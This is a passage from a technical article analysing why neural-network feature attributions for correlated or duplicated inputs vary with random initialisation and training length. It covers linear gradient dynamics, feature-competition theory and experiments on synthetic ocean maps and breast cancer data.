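and the gradient for w₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. Adding and subtracting the two equations separates the problem. Each step multiplies the error in the sum w₁ + w₂ by 1 − η(1 + ρ), and the error in the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 − η(1 − ρ).

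With ρ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the error in the sum falls to about 1% of its initial size within 20 steps. The error in the difference falls by only 0.1% per step. The table gives the share that remains:

| Correlation | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 (copies) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

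Libraries that define the loss without the factor of one half double these rates.

The error remaining in the difference barely affects the loss. An error of 1 in the difference adds 0.005 to the mean squared error, compared with 0.995 for the same error in the sum. A training run can therefore look fully converged while the ranking of the two inputs still depends mostly on the seed.

In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) solve the case with any number of inputs. They split the weights into independent directions, each learning at a speed proportional to how much the data vary along it. Directions without variation form what they call a frozen subspace, where the weights keep their starting values however long training lasts. Copying an input creates one such direction, and having fewer examples than inputs creates many, even if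 no two inputs are copies. With 100 patients and 1,000 gene measurements per patient, at least 90% of the directions in a linear model are frozen.

They also find that stopping early is often best for prediction, since the slow directions are most prone to fitting noise. In their linear model, when the weights start at zero, a well-chosen stopping time gives an error within 3% of that from the best possible L2 penalty. However, early stopping ends training while the weights in the slow directions still depend on their starting values, so it can make the attribution ranking depend more on the seed even when it improves prediction.

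Adam may shorten this phase when the inputs are not exact copies. Once the sum has converged, the remaining gradient is small, but Adam divides it by the gradient's recent size, so the difference can shrink quickly if each step uses the whole dataset. With small batches, sampling noise keeps the divisor large, which weakens the speed-up.

### Longer training and the sample

Longer training makes seeds agree, but they agree on an order that the sample chose. If q is the share of the starting difference that remains, the difference during training is

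q × (starting difference) + (1 − q) × (least-squares difference).

Only the starting difference varies between seeds. The least-squares difference depends on the dataset, and its variance across datasets is 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)), as given earlier.

Consider 500 rows, noise variance 1, a correlation of 0.99 and two inputs whose true coefficients are equal. The least-squares difference then has a standard deviation of 0.63. Suppose that a particular dataset happens to favour x₁ by that amount and that the starting difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 over seeds. With a learning rate of 0.1, the seeds behave as follows:

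| Steps | Average difference | Seeds that rank x₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 45% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | practically none |

After 3,000 steps, x₁ ranks first in every run, although the two inputs are equally important in the population. This arbitrary ranking would therefore appear stable in a test that changed only the seed.

Random batches add some variation between runs, which does not disappear if the learning rate stays constant. With batches of 50 in this example, the standard deviation of this variation is about 0.04, too small to reverse a difference of 0.63.

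Weight decay shrinks the difference due to the training sample as well as the starting difference. It multiplies the final difference by (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + λ). At a correlation of 0.99, λ = 0.0001 reduces it by 1% and λ = 0.01 halves it. The sign doesn't change, so in this model weight decay narrows the gap between the inputs without changing their eventual order, which is the same for every seed.

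### Kaiming, Xavier and PyTorch starts compared

The symmetry argument applies equally to all the standard schemes, but the size of the initial gap depends on the scale of the starting weights. For a linear network with 30 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, the variance formula above gives the gap between two coefficients a standard deviation of 0.52 under Kaiming initialisation, 0.25 under Xavier and 0.09 under the PyTorch default.

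Training then changes the output weights. Suppose the two inputs are the only active ones and the target requires their coefficients to add up to 1. Under gradient flow, the two layers reinforce each other until the coefficients reach that sum, and the equations have an exact solution. If the coefficients initially add up to zero, the overall size of the output weights, √(Σ v_i²), grows by about 1% under Kaiming initialisation, 3% under Xavier and 37% under the PyTorch default. If the inputs are exact copies, the gap between their coefficients grows in proportion.

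If the correlation is 0.99 instead of 1, the gap also shrinks over time, and larger starting weights make it shrink faster. In a two-layer linear network, the rate is 1 − ρ times a multiplier, which is the sum of the squared output weights plus half the sum of the squared D_i. The multiplier is about 8.7 for Kaiming, 3.7 for Xavier and 1.7 for the PyTorch default. The table shows the standard deviation of the gap over seeds, for a learning rate of 0.01 and a sample that favours neither input. All of its figures are calculated, not measured in trained networks.

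| Starting weights | Initial gap | Exact copies, trained | Correlation 0.99, 1,000 steps | Correlation 0.99, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.007 |
| Xavier | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| PyTorch default | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

When the two inputs are exact copies, Kaiming initialisation leaves by far the largest gap. When they are only correlated, it starts with the largest gap but has the smallest after 5,000 steps. Kaiming initialisation therefore makes attributions more dependent on the seed than Xavier does only for some combinations of correlation, learning rate and training length.

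In the exact-copy column, each copy ranks first in half of the runs under all three schemes, but the frequency of dominance differs. One copy receives at least twice the attribution of the other in about 52% of runs under Kaiming, 19% under Xavier and fewer than 1% under the PyTorch default. Large starting weights can therefore make one feature dominant without any process that amplifies the initial difference. The effect is relatively stronger for weak features. If the pair's coefficients must add up to only 0.1, a gap of 0.12 between them gives the copies opposite signs.

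Making the network wider doesn't reduce the initial gap under Kaiming initialisation or the PyTorch default. More hidden units contribute to the sum, but each has a smaller output weight, and the two effects cancel. Under Xavier initialisation the first-layer weights shrink as well, so with 1,000 hidden units the initial gap falls from 0.25 to about 0.09.

With ReLU units, about half of the hidden layer is active for a given case before training, which halves the variance and reduces the initial gaps in the input gradient to about 0.37, 0.17 and 0.06. If training then concentrates the output on a few units with large output weights, the gap grows for the cases that activate those units. The gap shrinks if training switches units off.

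### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

Researchers call training lazy when the weights move so little, relative to their starting values, that the network behaves almost like a linear model in its weights. Kunin and colleagues cite work by Jacot and others showing that infinitely wide networks train this way. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between examples, and the initialisation determines how that similarity is measured. In the feature-learning regime, the weights start small and grow by large factors, so the data shape most of their final values.

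The two-layer example shows both regimes. Under Kaiming initialisation, the output weights grow by only 1% in overall size, which is close to lazy. If every starting weight is ten times smaller, the output weights grow almost sixfold. The gap between the coefficients of exact copies also grows sixfold, but only from 0.005 to 0.03, so the final coefficients are typically about 0.515 and 0.485. This split is more even than under Kaiming initialisation, despite the gap's larger relative growth.

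Smaller initial weights lengthen training, but not by much. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, show that a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs first plateaus and then learns each pattern in a rapid, S-shaped rise. The plateau lengthens only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink. Their simulations of a network with tanh units produced similar curves, though they warn that the match probably depends on the task.

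Experiments by Das and colleagues confirm that large starting weights can still affect a network after it has fit its training data. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every starting scale they tried gave at least 99.5% training accuracy. But test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, and extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs made almost no difference. With Adam, test accuracy varied by only 4.3 points across scales. These figures measure only accuracy, however, and training can remove the effect of the starting scale while preserving the initial difference between two copied inputs.

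Some evidence suggests that starting weights matter little for attributions. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) examined classifiers trained on images with one informative block and one uninformative block, and concluded that random initialisation has little effect on input gradients after training. However, that experiment was about why gradients fall on the uninformative block, not how attributions divide credit between inputs that carry the same information.

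The result that small initial weights lead to an even split of attribution applies to exact copies of an input in a linear network. If the inputs differ even slightly, or the architecture makes an input's influence grow faster the larger it already is, a small initial difference can grow until one input receives most of the attribution.

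## Theory of competing features: how one can win from a small head start

A feature with a small initial lead comes to dominate the others when a feature's influence grows faster the larger it already is. This can happen if each feature passes through its own multiplicative or nonlinear path before the network adds the signals together. Image networks and networks that combine several data sources often have this structure, but an ordinary dense layer does not.

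### Two features with separate paths

Suppose two features carry the same signal and the prediction depends on the sum of their coefficients, w₁ + w₂. Each coefficient is now the product of L equal weights along its own path, so w_j = u_j^L. The loss has the same gradient for both coefficients, because only their sum matters. Writing g for the negative of that gradient, gradient flow changes the weights at the rate

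du_j/dt = g × L × u_j^(L−1).

With L = 1, both weights grow at the rate g, so their difference stays constant. With L = 2, both weights grow at the same proportional rate, so their ratio stays constant. With L = 3, each weight u_j grows at the rate 3g × u_j², so 1/u_j falls at the rate 3g for both features and the difference between the reciprocals stays constant.

The table shows the result when u₁ starts at 0.011, u₂ starts at 0.010 and training continues until w₁ + w₂ = 1:

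| L | Constant during training | Value | First feature's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ − u₂ | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| 2 | u₁/u₂ | 1.1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ | 9.09 | 99.9% |

In the last row, the reciprocals start at 90.9 and 100. When u₁ gets close to 1, its reciprocal has fallen to about 1 and the other to about 10. The second weight is then about 0.1, and its coefficient, which is the cube of the weight, is only about 0.001.

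Saxe and colleagues derived the growth law behind this example. In a path of L equal weights, the coefficient w grows at a rate proportional to w^(2−2/L) multiplied by the remaining error. For a given error, the relative growth rate is therefore proportional to w^(1−2/L), which rises with w only if L is greater than 2. Their exact solutions cover signals that do not interact, so the competition for a shared target in the table extends their work.

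The result for L = 3 also depends on very small starting weights. If the first feature still starts 10% ahead but both weights are ten times larger, at 0.11 and 0.10, its final share falls to 87%. With starting weights of 0.275 and 0.25, about the size of Kaiming weights for a layer with 30 inputs, its final share is 70%, compared with 57% before training.

Dominance can also be temporary. Suppose the features have a correlation of 0.99, the least-squares solution gives them equal coefficients, and the network trains on squared error. Once the first feature has fitted the target, the second feature's gradient is still about 1% of its original size. From the small starts in the table with L = 3, the second coefficient takes about ten times as long to reach half of its final value as the initial fit took. At a correlation of 0.9, it takes only about as long as the initial fit. In classification,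 however, the gradient from an example fades once the network classifies it correctly by a wide margin, which can leave almost no gradient for the slower feature.

### Multi-view data

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that one feature can win in this way in a classifier. The proof assumes "multi-view" data, in which each class has two features and either is usually enough to identify it, as wheels or headlights identify a car. In the paper's introductory case, 80% of the examples show both features of their class, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Each example also contains a faint trace of a feature from another class.

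In the formal model, an image is a set of patches, and each feature is a direction that appears in a few of them, at right angles to every other feature's direction. The network multiplies each patch by each hidden unit's weights, applies an activation function and adds up the results. The two features share hidden units but usually occupy different patches, so the activation function acts on each feature separately. A unit's alignment with a feature is the inner product of the unit's weights and the feature's direction, and it corresponds to u_j in the earlier example.

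The activation is a smoothed ReLU. For an input z and a small threshold b, it equals

- 0 if z is negative,
- z^q / (q × b^(q−1)) if z is between 0 and b,
- z − (1 − 1/q) × b if z is above b.

The smoothed ReLU's slope between 0 and b is (z/b)^(q−1), so a small alignment grows at a rate proportional to its (q−1)th power, as a weight does in a path with L = q. Allen-Zhu and Li mainly use q = 4 and state that their result holds for any constant q of at least 3, which is the range in which a relative lead widens. An ordinary ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so with fixed output weights it would leave the difference between two positive alignments unchanged, as when L = 1.

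Each class has many hidden units, and the unit best aligned with a view matters most because its alignment grows fastest. With 100 units and Gaussian starting weights, the largest alignments for two views differ by about 19% on average. The view with the larger alignment reaches the linear part of the activation first. In the introductory example, the network can then classify 90% of the training examples, and their gradients shrink. It memorises the other 10% from noise in the images without learning the second view, so it reaches 100% accuracy in training but only 90% on new data.

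The theorem states that, for almost every class, the trained network learns exactly one of the two views. Which view it learns depends on the starting weights. Training uses the whole dataset at every step, so batch order cannot explain the difference. The theorem therefore ties the outcome to initialisation, which the symmetry argument alone could not do. When the two views are evenly balanced, two networks trained independently on k classes together learn about 1.5k of the 2k views, so they rely on the same view in only about half of the classes.

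Chance differences in the training sample would rarely override the starting weights here. Suppose q = 4, each class has 500 examples, and each view's strength varies uniformly between 1 and 2. Sampling noise then typically changes the lead a view needs by about 2%, far less than the 19% gap in alignment. Retraining on the same data should therefore produce frequent flips, unlike in the least-squares example, where the sample fixed the order.

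Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li on real images support parts of this account. Ten ResNet-34 image classifiers trained with different seeds produced heatmaps that highlighted different parts of the same pictures of cars. The heatmaps were compared by eye on a few pictures, without measuring how often the highlighted part changed between seeds. They also do not isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the seeds controlled the randomness of stochastic gradient descent as well, and training used random crops and flips.

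Their other experiments provide numbers but are less direct. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the ten networks averaged 71.7% accuracy. Averaging their outputs raised this by 5.2 points to 76.9%, as one would expect if the networks had learned different views. Training networks to match the averaged output should push each of them to learn both views, and networks trained this way gained only 2.0 points from averaging. On synthetic Gaussian inputs, averaging gave essentially no gain.

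They also checked whether real networks contain redundant features. They took the output of the first block of a trained ResNet-28-4, kept one eighth of its channels and trained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 76.9%. Different subsets of the channels are nearly sufficient on their own, as the theory requires. However, this experiment does not show that the starting weights determine which subsets a full network uses.

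### Competition between two data sources

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) applies similar mathematics to networks with two kinds of input, or modalities, such as a product's picture and its description. Each modality has its own encoder, a layer of smoothed ReLU units, and the network adds the two encoders' outputs to score each class. This setup is closer to the usual attribution problem than the multi-view model is, because the competing signals enter through separate inputs.

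For each class and modality, the theory needs two numbers. One is u, the largest initial alignment between a hidden unit and the modality's signal for that class. The other is d, which measures the signal's strength in the training data and is proportional to the average of its qth power. Up to a constant, the alignment then grows according to

du/dt = d × u^(q−1).

It follows that 1/u^(q−2) falls at the constant rate (q−2) × d. The alignment becomes large when this reciprocal approaches zero, which takes a time proportional to 1/(d × u^(q−2)), with u at its starting value. The modality that gets there first is the one with the larger value of

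u × d^(1/(q−2)).

Huang and colleagues prove that, for each class, one modality almost always leads on this measure by a factor of at least 1 + 1/polylog(K), where K is the number of classes and polylog(K) is a power of log K. This minimum lead shrinks very slowly as K grows, and it is large enough to decide the outcome.

Their analysis divides training into two phases. In the first, the leading alignment grows from its small random initial value to the activation's threshold. In the second, the units for the leading modality operate on the linear part of the activation, and the loss falls quickly. They prove that the other alignment stays near its initial size until the loss has almost converged, so it never catches up.

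Huang and colleagues describe the losing encoder's performance as almost random guessing, but their theorem guarantees less than that. It gives the encoder an error of at least 1/K when the network has to classify from that modality alone, whereas random guessing among K classes is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. An encoder that failed on one class and was perfect on the others would have an error of 1/K.

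They also trained a real network to classify items from images and text, then tested its image encoder separately. For some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", the encoder's accuracy was zero after joint training, although a network trained only on images classified some of those items correctly. Joint training can therefore suppress a usable signal. However, the experiment compared classes and training methods, so it does not show that a different random start would have reversed the outcome.

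### When the same feature wins every time

A stronger signal can override the starting weights. Suppose q = 4 and one modality's signal is 10% stronger. Its value of d is then 1.1⁴ = 1.46 times as large, so to win, the weaker modality needs an initial alignment at least √1.46 = 1.21 times that of the stronger one. The table gives the odds, calculated from the formula above, when each modality has 100 units per class and Gaussian starting weights.

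| Strength of the stronger signal, relative to the weaker | Alignment lead the weaker one needs | Random starts in which the weaker one wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 50% |
| 1.1 | 21% | 21% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 3% |
| 2 | 300% | practically none |

Huang and colleagues prove that the weaker modality wins with probability at least m^(−O(1)), where m is the number of units per class and O(1) is a constant that depends on the signals. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly note that even when one view is consistently stronger, the random initialisation can reverse the order in which a network learns the views. Both statements are correct, but the probability can be far too small for the weaker feature to win in any of 50 or even 1,000 training runs.

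If one signal is twice as strong as the other, the random start would therefore have almost no influence on the result. The same feature would dominate the ranking every time the network is retrained, so the flip rate would be zero.

Differences in learning speed matter in shallower paths too. Saxe and colleagues found that the time a two-layer linear network needs to learn a signal is inversely proportional to the signal's strength. In the earlier example with w_j = u_j^L, if L = 2, both weights start at 0.010 and the first feature's gradient is 10% larger throughout, the first feature ends with 69% of the total. The second feature would need a starting weight 47% larger than the first's to end with an equal share.

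If both weights start ten times smaller, the required lead rises to 82%. Smaller starting weights make the random start less important when L = 2, because the faster feature has longer to pull ahead. When L = 3, a lead of about 10% is enough at either scale. The number of multiplications in each path therefore affects how unequal the final attributions are and how often the random start decides which feature wins.

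### Changing the loss or the starting point

A head start can lead to dominance only if the loss allows the network to stop learning the other feature. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows this by comparing two ways of training the same network. The data follow a slightly simplified version of the multi-view model, and the network uses Xavier initialisation. A feature counts as learned if the network still classifies an example correctly after the class's other feature is replaced by zeros.

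With ordinary training, the network learns exactly one feature for almost all classes. The initial gap between the alignments grows until the larger one is enough to classify the examples, and then the gradients shrink. With midpoint mixup, which averages pairs of examples and their labels, the network learns both features for every class with high probability. One feature still starts ahead, but the other catches up.

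A simple version of their data shows why. Each example contains the first feature of its class with strength β and the second with strength 1 − β, where β varies from example to example. Averaging examples from two classes gives a target of 50% for each class. A network that relies on one feature gives a class more than 50% when that feature is strong and less when it is weak. Equal weights on both features cancel this variation, because β + (1 − β) is always 1. The lagging feature therefore keeps receiving a gradient until the two weights are roughly equal. This result depends on the strengths being linked, so it may not extend to features whose strengths vary independently.

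Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with ResNet-18 image classifiers. They attached a second image, drawn from a fixed but different class, to every training image as extra colour channels, and scaled the two images by γ and 1 − γ. At test time, they replaced the second image with zeros. The average error over five runs was:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8% | 69.3% |
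| Midpoint mixup | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Standard mixup, random proportions | 18.5% | 53.4% |

Mixup clearly made the networks less dependent on the attached image. But the results do not look like random all-or-nothing competition. If each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had been an independent coin toss between the two images, the error under ordinary training would have varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 16 points, but the reported figure was about 2. The networks probably learned something from both images in most classes, or favoured the same one each time.

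Midpoint mixup changes the loss and leaves the distribution of starting weights alone, so it cannot show whether a different start changes the winner. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, address that question by training the encoders separately before joint training. They call the product u × d^(1/(q−2)) a modality's effective competitive strength, and prove what happens when separate training changes it:

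- Training the leading modality increases its advantage.
- Training the weaker modality too briefly leaves the outcome unchanged.
- Training the weaker modality for too long makes it dominate instead.
- A suitable amount of training in between brings the two close enough together for the network to learn both.

In this model, changing the initialisation changes which feature wins. Tang and colleagues use the same data model and growth law as Huang and colleagues, so their result is not fully independent confirmation. It follows from the formula once the initial alignments have changed.

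Their experiment on CREMA-D, an audio-visual dataset, shows that the starting point can matter in real networks. With five epochs of separate audio training, extending the separate visual training from 1 to 100 epochs raised final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. But we can't tell from accuracy which modality the network relied on. The longer schedule also gave the visual encoder 99 more epochs to learn useful features, a much larger change than drawing new random weights. A more direct test would keep the data and training schedule fixed, swap the two modalities' initial alignments and measure whether their attributions also swapped.

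### From learned features to attribution scores

In the idealised networks, the winning feature would receive most of the attribution. If the losing alignment remains at 1% of the activation's threshold and q = 4, the activation's slope there is one millionth. The losing feature would then contribute almost nothing to the input gradient, and SHAP would give it very little credit. The theorems establish whether a network can classify from one feature alone, not how attribution scores are divided. If a network can classify from either feature, the credit might still be split 90 to 10.

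Modalities also compete separately for each class. One modality might win for half the classes and the other for the rest. Local attributions would then strongly favour one modality in nearly every case, while the two would appear about equal in a global average over all classes. With only two classes, the same process could leave one modality dominant for both.

The assumptions are far from the conditions in most trained networks. The proofs apply when the number of classes is sufficiently large, the features are at right angles and the starting alignments are far below the activation's threshold. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the number of dimensions in each patch is at least proportional to k²⁰, where k is the number of classes. With a constant of one, ten classes would mean 10²⁰ dimensions and starting alignments of around 10⁻¹⁰. They stress that their choices are not the tightest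 possible, but the proof does not cover a layer with 30 inputs and weights of 0.26.

As in the symmetry argument, each feature has the same chance of leading at the start under Xavier as under Kaiming initialisation. The choice does affect how much the lead grows, and in the example with L = 3 it grows more when the initial weights are smaller.

Duplicate columns in a dense layer do not compete in this way because the layer adds them before applying the activation. A hidden unit computes σ(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂), where σ is the activation, so the activation's slope is the same for both columns and gives the larger weight no advantage. The difference between the weights therefore keeps its starting value, as in the case L = 1.

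The outcome could change if the network processed each column separately. In a network that computes σ(W₁x₁) + σ(W₂x₂), each column's activation has its own slope, so a smoothed ReLU with q = 3 or more would amplify the larger weight's initial lead if both weights were positive and sufficiently small. With the same duplicate columns and starting weights from the same distribution, this network could let one column dominate almost completely, while a network that combines the columns before the activation would preserve the small initial gap.

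## Experiments with correlated inputs

Theory predicts that dense networks with different starting weights will divide credit between strongly correlated inputs differently, and that longer training will reduce the disagreement unless the inputs are exact copies. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) studied dense ReLU networks in a setting close to the one the theory describes. They retrained networks at nine levels of correlation, using artificial data with known correct attributions.

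### Artificial ocean maps

The data are synthetic monthly maps of sea surface temperature on a coarse grid of 18 × 32 cells. Each of the 460 cells not on land is one input to the network. To make the maps, Krell and colleagues measured how the temperatures in these cells correlate in real records, then sampled from a multivariate normal distribution.

They strengthened the correlations in nine steps by mixing the real correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, which describes a map where every cell has the same value. Each step starts from the previous step's matrix and gives the ones more weight, from 0.1 in the first step to 0.9 in the last. If the steps are applied as written, two cells with no correlation in the real data would have a correlation of 0.1 after the first step, 0.85 after the fifth, 0.94 after the sixth and 0.9996 after the ninth.

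The target is a sum of 460 separate functions, one for each cell:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₆₀(x₄₆₀).

Each function is a random curve made of straight segments. The cells do not interact, so the true attribution of a cell is the value of its own function. The target contains no noise, so a network with enough data could in principle learn the function exactly.

The networks had six hidden layers, narrowing from 512 units to 16. For each correlation matrix, Krell and colleagues trained ten networks on each of four dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 maps, making 360 networks in total. They explained the predictions mainly with KernelSHAP and Input × Gradient. Input × Gradient multiplies each input's value by the gradient for that input, which gives w_j x_j in a linear model.

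Explainer noise should have had little effect on the results. Input × Gradient is deterministic, and KernelSHAP used 10,000 evaluations per map because its scores still changed between repeats at 5,000.

Krell and colleagues say that the ten networks in each set differ only in the seed that initialises their weights. They do not say whether all ten runs used the same batch order or set aside the same 10% of the maps for validation. In many training scripts, one seed controls the initial weights, the batch order and the validation split. The experiment still comes closer to isolating initialisation than most retraining studies do, but it doesn't establish that initialisation was the only difference. Krell and colleagues also do not name an initialisation scheme, so their results cannot show whether Kaiming and Xavier initialisation behave differently.

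### Agreement between retrained networks

To compare two attribution maps, Krell and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between them across the 460 cells. They compared the ten networks' maps with each other and with the true attributions, for 100 validation cases at a time.

With 1,000 training maps, average agreement rose at first as the inputs became more correlated, which surprised the researchers, and it did not fall later. They suspect that stronger correlation makes the maps simpler and the prediction task easier. But the agreement scores also became more spread out, sharply so at the sixth correlation matrix. Beyond that point, many attribution maps matched the truth closely, but more matched it poorly than at weaker correlations.

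More training data improved the average agreement. With a million maps, the networks came close to the true attributions at every level of correlation. This fits the theory for dense networks, because a larger dataset gives the network more information about the difference between two correlated inputs and usually more training steps to learn it. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

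The wider spread at high correlation may not mean that the seeds disagree more. When cells vary independently, every map contains a mixture of high and low values, but when they rise and fall together, some maps have mostly high values and others mostly low ones. If the networks have learned the function better in one range than in the other, their agreement will vary more from map to map, even if the networks are no more different from each other than before. The average agreement between networks measures the effect of the seed more directly, and it did not fall.

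Each correlation matrix also had its own randomly generated target function, so a change between neighbouring levels, such as the jump at the sixth matrix, could be partly due to the different function.

Krell and colleagues argue that the spread arises because the networks learned different functions, not because the attribution methods failed. They tested this by setting 50 randomly chosen cells to zero, the average value, and checking whether the change in the network's output matched the total attribution of those cells. They ran 30 trials per map and found that the match did not generally worsen as correlation increased. The test supports their view that the attributions describe each network reasonably well, although setting cells to zero produces maps unlike any in the highly correlated training data.

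They measured how concentrated the attributions were with the Gini index, which is 0 when all cells have equal scores and close to 1 when one cell has nearly all of the total. Concentration fell as correlation rose, so the networks spread attribution over more cells, and the results give no sign that single cells became dominant. One would expect this from a dense layer, which has no mechanism for amplifying one input's early lead over a correlated neighbour.

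However, part of that fall may come from how Input × Gradient uses the cell values. It gives a cell a score near zero whenever the cell's value is near zero. When all cells in a map have similar values, this effect no longer separates them, so the scores become more even without any change in the gradients. The index also covers all 460 cells and doesn't compare attributions within a correlated group.

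### Agreement and truth

When the ten networks agreed with each other, they also agreed with the true attributions. Krell and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between retrained networks as a warning sign when the true attributions are unknown. Disagreement is a good reason for caution, but agreement is less reassuring on real data than in their benchmark. If the target is noisy, all the networks can converge on whichever of two correlated inputs the sample happens to favour. The benchmark rules out this shared error because its target has no noise.

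The benchmark also assumes that an accurate network has learned something close to the true function. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, show that accuracy does not guarantee this. They trained a network to forecast the chaotic, three-variable Lorenz-63 system and derived reference attributions from the system's equations. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, yet its attributions could differ most from the references where its forecasts were best. They examined only one trained network, so they compared a model with the physics and did not measure variation between seeds.

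Interpreting any trend with correlation requires repeated training runs. *Hide&Seek* (2026) reports how often six explanation methods identified one important input at correlations from 0 to 0.9, averaged over three datasets with a single run on each. INVASE, one of these methods, scored 0.55 with no correlation, 0.06 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.72 at 0.2. Without repeated runs, we cannot tell how much of this variation comes from the correlation and how much from chance.

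### Grouping neighbouring cells

Krell and colleagues also calculated attributions for square blocks of cells, from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8. Different networks can give two neighbouring cells different individual attributions but the same total, as with two copies of one input.

The researchers used SHAP on only four of the ten networks because the calculations required a lot of computation. Agreement with the true attributions was substantially higher for 2 × 2 blocks than for single cells, and the gain tended to be larger for the more strongly correlated datasets. Agreement between the networks followed a very similar pattern. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in how credit was divided among neighbouring cells.

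Krell and colleagues calculated a block's attribution in two ways, by applying SHAP to the whole block as one input and by adding up the SHAP values of its cells. The results were almost identical, which they take as evidence that correlation had not distorted the SHAP values. But if a function is a sum of separate effects, the cells do not interact, so the two calculations must agree however strongly the inputs correlate. Their target was such a function, so any network that learned it well would give similar results both ways.

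Networks with interactions can behave differently. Krell and others earlier studied FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts coastal fog, and found that grouping the inputs at different scales could produce opposite descriptions of the model's behaviour.

Grouping makes the explanation less detailed. A grid of 18 × 32 cells contains only 144 blocks of 2 × 2, and a block's attribution does not show which of its cells matters. Grouping also cannot resolve disagreement between distant correlated cells, because no small block contains both. Such correlations are common in climate data, where ocean temperatures thousands of kilometres apart can move together.

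For tabular data, the equivalent would be to report one score for a group of correlated features, such as radius, perimeter and area. This works only if the analyst can identify the groups, which is hard because correlations in real data rarely have a natural cut-off.

### Twenty networks on the breast cancer data

Caraker and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on real data, where the correlations were known but the true attributions were not. They trained 20 dense networks (multilayer perceptrons) on the Wisconsin breast cancer data and ranked the 30 features by KernelSHAP. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 (87%) had a flip rate above 10%.

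The flip rate here appears to be the share of the 20 networks that order a pair of features differently from the majority. The largest reported value is 0.500, which matches an even split, whereas counting disagreeing pairs of networks would give 0.526 for the same split. If the rate is the minority share, a pair of features counts as unstable when at least three networks reverse the majority order.

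Worst perimeter and worst area, which describe the largest cell nuclei in each sample, have a correlation of 0.98. Their flip rate was 0.40, so eight networks ranked them one way and 12 the other. This is close to the average of 0.41 expected for 20 networks if both orders are equally likely. The expected rate is below 0.50 because the flip rate always counts the smaller group.

Most other pairs were far from random. The mean flip rate over all 435 pairs was 0.28, compared with the 0.41 expected if every ranking were random. The 87% figure shows that at least some disagreement was widespread, but it makes the rankings look less alike than they were.

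Correlation cannot explain all of the instability. When Caraker and colleagues group the features by correlation, 301 of the pairs (about 69%) consist of features from the same group. Even if all 301 were unstable, 79 of the 380 unstable pairs would still combine features from different groups.

Unrelated features can also swap places if their average attributions are similar. Correlation adds to this problem because credit can shift from one feature to the other. If two attributions each have a standard deviation of 0.01 across networks, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.014 when they vary independently, but 0.02 when their total is fixed and one gains what the other loses. Caraker and colleagues point out that the total also varies between trained models, so the increase may be smaller in practice.

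Flip rates measure only the order of the features, so these figures are no evidence that either perimeter or area became dominant.

### Explainer noise and the meaning of the seed

Some of these flips might have come from explainer noise. To check this, Caraker and colleagues explained one trained network 20 times, drawing a different set of background rows each time.

| What varied | Pairs with a flip rate above 10% | Mean flip rate | Worst perimeter against worst area |
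|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trained networks | 380 (87%) | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 50 background rows, one network | 47 (11%) | 0.03 | 0 |
| 200 background rows, one network | 18 (4%) | 0.02 | 0 |

The control makes it very unlikely that the choice of background rows caused most of the flips. Using 200 rows instead of 50 more than halved the number of unstable pairs but took four times as much computation. The perimeter and area never changed places in either test.

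The control covers only one network, and explainer noise matters most when two attributions are close. If the attributions for perimeter and area were clearly different in that network, repeated explanations would never reverse their order, but the same amount of noise might reverse it in another network. Repeating the control on several of the 20 networks would have given a better estimate of how often explainer noise reverses the order.

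Caraker and colleagues conclude that variation "under random initialization" drives the 40% flip rate for perimeter and area. However, their seeds also change the data split, and they mention no exception for the networks. The 20 networks therefore probably learned from different patients as well as starting from different weights, so the design doesn't support attributing the flips to initialisation alone.

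Even two identical networks can produce different global rankings if the averages cover different test rows. The explainer control used the same test rows and no retraining, so the difference between 87% and 11% combines the effects of new weights, new training rows and new test rows.

The seed probably also controlled other parts of training. Caraker and colleagues identify the fixed network by "random_state=0", scikit-learn's name for the seed setting. In scikit-learn's multilayer perceptron, this setting determines the starting weights and biases, the order of the training batches and, if early stopping is on, the rows held back for validation. Their check with a fixed data split used only boosted trees, so it cannot show how much of the networks' instability would remain on fixed data.

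### Why similar importance matters

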